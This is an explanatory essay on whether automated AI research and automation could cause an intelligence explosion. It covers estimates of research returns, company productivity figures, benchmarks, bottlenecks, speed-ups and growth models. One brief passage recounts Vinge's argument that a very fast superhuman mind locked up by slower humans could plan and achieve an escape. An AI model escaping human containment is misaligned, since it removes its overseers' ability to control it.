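In the first case, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years, which is the hyperbolic pattern. In the second, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly, even though AI does all the research. Full automation is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. Progress might still be fast at first, when the workforce jumps from thousands of people to millions of AI systems, but it would then slow down.

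### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who applied this method to three areas of AI in 2025. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, and their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

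The 90 per cent ranges for the three areas are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast an explosion would be if the central estimates were right. They average the estimates for the three areas, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They start from the current pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

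But a λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists normally cap λ at 1, on the assumption that researchers get in one another's way. The number of chips may have grown along with the number of researchers, so that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which would make the estimate of r too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed supply of chips. If λ is really 1 and r stays the same, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. If the true r is 0.9 and the bias has raised the estimate to 1.4, that acceleration never happens.

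Other errors could push the estimates the opposite way. For example, the estimates mostly leave out the improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run. The formula also treats all researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

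*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that implausible and splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, how much work a given number of chips does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r that must exceed 1.

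Tadepalli's main estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so the first condition holds comfortably and the second only just. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of those could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. The finding that efficiency was the weaker side in 80 per cent of the simulations is more robust. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion.

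### How much of the work AI already does

Unfortunately, the companies publish much more about how much of the work AI does than about efficiency. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now contributes eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues report a broader measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

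The research itself has not sped up nearly as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74 per cent of the old time, so research would run only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also helps people with the remaining work, which raises the figure, but people have to check AI's work, which lowers it.

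METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out in July that research depends on computing power as well as labour, so researchers could become more than twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress. METR (2026) guesses that doubling it would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5 times, and adds that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which Redwood Research takes to mean about 40 times.

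These guesses matter because, in a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would without AI. If that estimate and METR's guess are both right, the pace of progress had already doubled, which Anthropic denies. The staff probably overestimated, and Anthropic itself thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and found it to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such things.

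OpenAI's figures have the same limits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. But an agent can run for a whole day and produce nothing useful. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' work was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind its activity figures. Spending is rising fast, but it is an even weaker measure of results. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day in August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some use up to $23,000 worth.

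Success rates are more informative, and they have improved quickly. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Such code can make models cheaper to run, so the agents are weak at one kind of work that improves efficiency. Tadepalli thinks efficiency is the side of progress most likely to hold the loop back.

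None of these figures is an estimate of r. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's September report. A company could automate 90 per cent of its research and still have an r below 1.

### Choosing the right experiments

AI does best when someone has already set the goal and decided how to score the result. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

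Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. However, their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

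Human researchers also need what they call taste, the judgement to pick good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results correctly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests experiment design and interpretation separately from coding skill. It uses eight new research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

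Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each problem under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model that matches that attempt in half the computing time scores 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Opus 4.8, an older model in the same series, had scored 0.84, so the leading models have moved from slightly below the best experts to above them. The leading score doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

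The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' results, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without the acceleration that would suggest the start of an explosion. Newer models mostly reach a good answer much sooner. They also have habits a careful scientist would avoid. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller improvement.

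Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the scientific literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent adjusted a standard recipe, and 8 per cent changed a known component. The results therefore do not establish that AI lacks the originality an explosion would need. The problems may not have required inventions, or 40 hours on one chip may have been too little time and computing power to produce any. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with ideas on the scale of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) arriving years apart. If so, AI could keep improving AI for some time without original ideas.

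The more serious doubt about TasteVal is that its problems are tidier than real research, because every experiment gets a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also does not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. TASTE, a separate benchmark from Anthropic, comes closer to that. The model is given 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers would agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

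### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues discuss several frictions. One is diminishing returns, which r measures, so people who disagree about them mostly disagree about whether r is above 1. Even if r is above 1 now, it must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. Economists have tested the formula only on growth of a few per cent a year, and it may not hold for growth many times faster.

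Computing power for experiments may be a harder limit. Millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips, and an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the little evidence available suggests that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion.

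One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. By TasteVal's measure, replacing the best human expert with Opus 5.5 helps as much as making the chip 2.3 times as fast. Thinking for longer between experiments may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 do this, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the range of uncertainty included no gain. But a test on one chip cannot show whether small experiments predict the results of a training run on many thousands of chips. New evidence would help more on this friction than on any of the others.

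Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current pace past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Developers have partly solved this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. Much AI research also works this way, since an agent can change some code and measure whether the model improves. Biology lacks such quick checks because cells take time to grow. A data shortage might therefore slow progress in other fields while still allowing AI research to accelerate.

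Some tasks may resist automation, and they matter more as everything else speeds up. At Anthropic, Claude already writes code faster than people can review it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic has since automated part of the review and estimates that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

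In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though there are always some tasks that only people can do, provided their share shrinks fast enough. In the main estimate, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work each time the length of the tasks it can handle doubles. The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder. Deciding whether to release a dangerous model might take only an afternoon, but people could reasonably refuse to hand that decision over, however capable AI becomes.

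Finally, training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by training more efficiently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time taken by each cycle of AI improvement the generation time, and shows that progress cannot become infinite at a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues likewise find that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents a mathematical singularity in their models.

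But growth without a mathematical singularity can still be extremely fast. Suppose each generation takes three months, and AI improves by a factor of 2 in the first, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. After a year it is 32,768 times better. Ord points out that economists' usual formula excludes such growth, because in that formula anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time. A fixed training time would therefore prevent infinite growth, but people living through the year might not notice the difference.

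### What AI researchers thought

AI researchers were divided about the explosion argument long before they had data like this. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The argument they put to them was that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Asked how likely this was to be broadly correct, the respondents answered:

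| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

When the survey team asked again in 2023, a majority gave the argument roughly even odds or better of being right. Both surveys show that the idea was never limited to a fringe, but they are poor evidence about whether it is true. The respondents knew how to build AI models, but few had studied how research effort turns into progress, which the answer depends on. They also answered before AI agents could do hours of research on their own.

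### Thorstad's case against

Thorstad also wrote before most of this evidence appeared. The hypothesis he argues against is demanding because it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

Thorstad starts from the principle that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he argues convincingly that earlier advocates did not provide it. To support the idea that better designers build proportionately better machines, Chalmers had compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The research effort needed to keep chips improving at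 the same pace rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, whereas Bostrom had assumed that computers kept doubling in capacity on a roughly constant amount of effort.

Thorstad also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep. In 1960, three scientists fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. Li and colleagues give the exact date as Friday 13 November. Population growth slowed decades before that date, which passed last month.

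His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. This is true and important, but it does not settle whether r is above 1. In his own example of chips, capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is only about four doublings. That gives a ratio of about 5. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and the workforce had grown with their capacity, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find. The ratio for software is probably much lower, but it could still be above 1.

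Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks has held up best. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest does not, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, since AI writes most of the code but research runs less than twice as fast. Thorstad and Chan and colleagues agree that physical limits will eventually stop any growth, but they disagree about how much can happen before then.

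His last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. He challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate now is the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. According to Anthropic, this was about 4 minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. But Tadepalli attributes slightly less than half of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. A loop running on a fixed supply of chips would not have that additional computing power.

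Models of the loop mostly avoid the problem of measuring intelligence, because they count how many automated researchers the chips can run. Ord notes that, strictly speaking, they describe an explosion of labour. A company could end up with hundreds of times as many automated researchers, each no cleverer than before. That might compress years of AI progress into months, which is all that Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion. It would not satisfy the hypothesis that Thorstad rejects.

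Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that growth would keep accelerating until machines were thousands of times more intelligent than people, but he was too confident in treating the whole idea as obviously false. A tenfold acceleration lasting a year or two requires much less, and it is now plausible because most central estimates of r are above 1 and the newest models beat experts at designing some kinds of experiment. It is still far from certain, since efficiency may improve too slowly and experiments may need too many chips. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains are not yet large enough to start such an acceleration.

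## Faster thinking without better thinking

Some writers think that very rapid growth in automated labour would be enough for a singularity. In their scenario, machine minds have the same talents and blind spots as people, but think much faster and exist in much larger numbers. These minds might be AI systems of ordinary human ability or emulated brains. The singularity would be an extreme case of accelerating change, with a century's worth of discoveries arriving in a year, all of which people could eventually have made themselves.

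Writers often imagine a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so such a mind would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds. But waiting for anything outside it would also seem to take a million times longer.

| Speed-up | A year of thought takes | An hour's wait feels like |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 6 weeks |
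| 1,000,000 | 31.5 seconds | 114 years |

Large speed-ups seem possible because neurons are slow. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a neuron fires only about 100 times a second. Anything a person does in one second, such as recognising a face, can therefore take at most about 100 steps in a row, however many neurons work in parallel. An ordinary processor in 2013 could run about 100 trillion steps in a row each day. People talking continuously for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would make only about a hundredth as many remarks.

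But a processor's step is a tiny operation, such as one multiplication, and a thought may need an enormous number of steps. Yudkowsky accepts that the first human-level AI might think more slowly than a person, even on a huge computer. Today's language models write much faster than people, but nowhere near a million times faster.

### The speed explosion

If machines designed computers, each faster generation could design the next one sooner. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put a version of this idea into equations. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years, thanks to a community of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. Let c be the size of that community, machines included, with c = 1 for the humans alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

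dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c, where A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

The first equation means that cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers. The second means that more researchers make computing cheaper faster, so that doubling the community cuts the halving time from four years to two. Starting from c = 1 and x = 1, the two combine into

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² makes the growth hyperbolic, so c becomes infinite at a finite date whenever R is above zero. If a year's budget would buy, at the starting price, as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, R is 1 and the date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth it is about 21 years away, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

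Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and instead projected a community 100 times as large within 11 years. To illustrate this, he listed inventions of the previous century, including aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in one year.

Solomonoff's model adds more researchers. In 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, published a version in which the researchers themselves get faster. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. Once machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next two years of research take one year, and so on:

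2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion because either could happen without the other. In a pure speed explosion, machines produce only ideas that a human engineer could have had.

Both versions assume that a given amount of research will always improve computers by the same percentage, however much research people and machines have already done. In the notation for the software loop, this means β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find. Solomonoff admitted that for undiscovered technologies, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The assumption is false for chips, because keeping up the old pace has taken more and more research. Progress could still accelerate, but more slowly than Solomonoff predicted.

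The 1996 version also assumes that thinking is the only slow part of making a chip. Suppose the first two-year cycle consists of 18 months of design and six months of manufacturing. Faster designers shorten only the design, so the cycles take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and then approach six. Speed never becomes infinite, but after ten years computers would be about 16,000 times as fast, compared with 32 times at the old pace.

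Yudkowsky himself gave up the argument. By 2013, the speed at which a processor could run steps one after another had hardly risen for almost a decade, so better chips mostly did more work in parallel. He also expected an AI to spread to existing computers and improve its own algorithms before waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge brought up speed when he argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. In his example, masters who think a million times more slowly than you have locked you in your home. You could spend five years planning an escape while less than three minutes passed for them. This advantage requires no special cleverness. Yudkowsky similarly asks when AI systems will start to act faster than governments, which need weeks or months to respond.

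Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks faster than a human but no better, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is also better in kind. To explain the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

Speeding up a dog's mind almost certainly would not let it learn algebra, because a dog that can't learn algebra in one year won't learn it in a thousand. Yudkowsky thinks something similar is true of people, some of whom probably cannot understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's mind by hand, one step at a time, and still not understand linear algebra.

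But a dog is a poor substitute for a fast human, because dogs don't write anything down and each one starts roughly where the last one did. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, and Yudkowsky argues that the main difference between their world and ours is time, during which one discovery made the next possible. A thousand years of human living produced things that nobody in the eleventh century had imagined. A fast human-level mind that can read, take notes and correct its mistakes could make the same kind of progress.

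Those thousand years involved billions of people with different ideas, and many experiments. Vinge doubted that one unchanging mind could keep going for so long. He wrote that after a few thousand years, which would take a day or two at a millionfold speed-up, it would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person.

The dog's mind therefore shows that speed cannot supply an ability a mind lacks altogether, but not how many such abilities humans lack. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think anything thinkable, so faster minds are possible but superintelligent ones are not. Yudkowsky finds this hard to believe of a species as young as ours. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment yet, but fast human-level researchers could try to build a better mind. If they succeeded, weak superhumanity would lead to strong superhumanity.

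### Speed, numbers and quality

Vinge's two categories leave out sheer numbers. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has three:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they vastly outperform any existing mind or group.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

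Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It is unclear whether a mind that was only fast would qualify. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so the differences matter most at the beginning.

Extra researchers cannot substitute for faster ones when each step of the work depends on the one before. Suppose a discovery takes ten such steps, and each takes one researcher a year and cannot be split. A million ordinary researchers would still need ten years, while one researcher working 1,000 times as fast would finish in under four days. Yudkowsky suspects that much of science is like this, because an extra decade seems to help it far more than extra scientists do. However, he attributes some of that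 difference to human institutions, and machines might organise themselves better.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, which weakens the example.

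AI systems could avoid some of that team's difficulties. The weaker players could not copy the stronger players' skill, but Solomonoff noted that once someone has trained one intelligent machine, training the next costs very little. He also thought two experts would achieve more "in the same head" than in the same room, because speech conveys so little of what each knows.

However, copies of a model tend to think alike. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that answer without first reasoning at length produced a narrow range of similar ideas. Reasoning models explored more widely, but neither kind spontaneously suggested that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely. A thousand copies of one model are therefore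 probably less useful than a thousand different scientists of the same ability, at least for choosing what to investigate.

### When thinking is not the slow part

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes about three days, but the experiments still take a year, so the whole project is only about 9.9 times as fast.

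This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the point about computers in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.9 and s is 1,000, which gives 1/(0.1 + 0.0009) ≈ 9.9.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
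|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 999 |

If a tenth of a project's original time is spent waiting, speeding up the thinking a millionfold instead of a thousandfold makes almost no difference to the total time. With a thousandfold speed-up, cutting the waiting from 10 per cent of the original time to 1 per cent makes the project about nine times faster.

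Fast thinkers might be able to spend less time waiting for experiments by running them side by side, learning more from existing data or designing faster instruments. Yudkowsky expects investment to go to whichever step is slowest. He also thinks people are currently the slowest part of most research, because most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep. In astronomy and particle physics, however, researchers schedule every minute on the telescopes and accelerators, so an astronomer who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time.

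The closed laboratories leave room for some speed-up, but not a thousandfold one. A laboratory that is empty two-thirds of the time could triple its use of the equipment. After that, its researchers would have to wait for the equipment, as the astronomers do.

Yudkowsky concedes that the time needed to build new instruments could hold back an intelligence explosion, but he suggested that if AI could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machinery built from molecules) would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem in 2020, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This shows that solving the thinking part of a problem can leave most of the work undone, though it does not refute Yudkowsky, who had a superintelligence in mind.

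### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics comes closest to pure thinking, and a recent example shows how quickly it can be done. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof that the list of these building blocks is complete, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

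If there were 50 agents, each produced about 25 lines a minute, day and night. The number of agents mattered too, because they could work on different parts of the proof at once. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how the agents began with a blueprint that divided the proof into about 100 milestones. Lean could check their work without anyone having to run an experiment.

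This was mostly faster thinking rather than better thinking, because human mathematicians had already found the proof. The agents still had to do some new mathematics. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the project had to depart from the published record, and one new result in group theory. It isn't fair to compare the agents' speed with the decades that the original proof took, because discovering a proof is much harder than translating it.

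Fermat's Last Theorem allows a better comparison because, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, people had expected the translation to take years. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows that Claude finished in about eleven days in August. If "years" meant five, that is more than 150 times as fast as expected.

Laboratory science has changed far less. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. Yet 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk, and 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. If such a small gain already lengthens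 the queue for experiments, a thousandfold gain in thinking speed would mostly lengthen it further.

The survey has weaknesses. Several of its authors work for Google, which sells AI. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey also did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, so a longer backlog could mean that scientists are collecting worse ideas. However, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that many of the hypotheses seemed worth considering.

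Checking AI output also uses up some of the time saved. Hall reports that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time on checking. In biology, this often means making a proposed molecule and testing it in a living system.

The way scientists use AI fits this pattern. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's science-related messages. Both take up a lot of a scientist's week, but speeding them up does not make a cell culture grow faster.

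Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), between 22 and 35 per cent of the proteins that Claude designed bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. At those rates, a laboratory would test about three to five designs for each success, instead of seven to ten. Speed also helped, because designing proteins for one target had traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months. But the higher success rate came from better designs, which still needed testing. Binding to a target is also only an early step towards a drug.

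### Where speed alone would be enough

A large speed-up alone could transform pure mathematics, theoretical computer science and the parts of programming where a computer can check the result. This has already started in mathematics. But people can't read proofs any faster than before, so their understanding may fall far behind what machines have proved.

Fields that rely on simulation would gain less. Codreanu told Gamble that these fields can complete the whole research cycle on computers, but are still limited by computing power, the cost of large simulations and data quality. A faster thinker can plan a simulation sooner, but the supercomputer takes just as long to run it. Much AI research has the same problem because it depends on long training runs.

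Robots can already carry out some chemistry experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation becomes much harder when an experiment involves animals, and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Medicine would gain least from speed alone, because faster thinking doesn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

Faster thinking alone looks unlikely to produce a general singularity. Fast human-level minds could make centuries of progress in mathematics within a few years, while biology and medicine might advance only a few times faster than today. To speed up the rest of science as much as mathematics, these minds would need far more laboratories, instruments and robots, which take factories, materials and energy to build.

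## Automation of the whole economy

Robots could build the extra laboratories and factories, and then build more robots. In this scenario, machines replace human labour everywhere, in mines and hospitals as well as offices, and output grows many times faster than it does now. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when world output in a year is at least 30 per cent above its previous peak. At that rate the economy doubles about every two and a half years, whereas at 2 per cent it takes 35. The scenario doesn't require any machine to be cleverer than a person. It would be a singularity in the sense of accelerating change, which would be visible in economic statistics.

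### Machines that buy more machines

A profitable company can buy more machines, but the supply of people depends on how many children were born twenty years ago. Extra machines become less and less useful when there are too few people to run them. If machines could do every job, companies could use part of each year's output to add machine workers as well as equipment.

In the simplest model, output is Y = A × K, where K is the stock of machines, including robots and computers, and A is what each dollar's worth produces in a year. People invest a share s of output in new machines, and a share d of the old ones wears out. While A stays constant, output grows at the rate sA − d. Suppose that s is 20 per cent, d is 5 per cent and each dollar of capital produces 40 cents a year, all of which are close to today's values. Then

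growth = 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 3% a year

So reinvestment alone gives steady exponential growth, and at today's productivity the rate would be quite ordinary. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show what changes when technology also improves. If A rises by 2 per cent a year, each machine leaves more output to reinvest, so the growth rate itself goes up:

| Years after full automation | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth rate |
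|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.40 | 5% |
| 35 | $0.80 | 13% |
| 70 | $1.60 | 29% |
| 105 | $3.20 | 61% |

Aghion and his co-authors call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen in their model if machines also do the research, because more output then allows more research, which raises A faster.

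The software loop has to run on a fixed supply of chips, so it speeds up only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. An automated economy can buy more chips, and more of everything else, so a much lower r is enough. Suppose society doubles both its machines and its research. The machines multiply output by 2^b, where b is 1 if twice as many machines make twice as much. The research eventually multiplies it by another 2^r. If b + r is above 1, output more than doubles, and the next doubling comes sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, taken from earlier research. If b is 1, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. Growth would still accelerate if b were 0.7.

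They also calculate that, even without technological progress, growth could exceed 30 per cent a year if a digital worker cost no more than $15,000 and society invested at least 20 per cent of its output. They arrive at $15,000 by assuming that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and pricing the equivalent hardware. If the brain performs ten times as many, which is also a plausible estimate, society would have to invest everything it produces to grow that fast.

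The $15,000 pays for a digital worker without a robot body. A spot-welding robot cost about $100,000 when they wrote, and if every digital worker needed one, the required investment would rise from 20 to about 83 per cent of output. Many jobs need no robot, and hardware prices keep falling. But the calculation shows that cheap digital workers are not enough for explosive growth if the robots they need stay expensive.

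### Growth over the very long run

World growth has accelerated before. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer examined a million years of population history and found, as Ord summarises it, that the population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more and better ideas, which led to more food, which supported more people. This hyperbolic loop is like the ones in AI research. It weakened in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that can do human work would restore it, because extra output could again produce extra workers.

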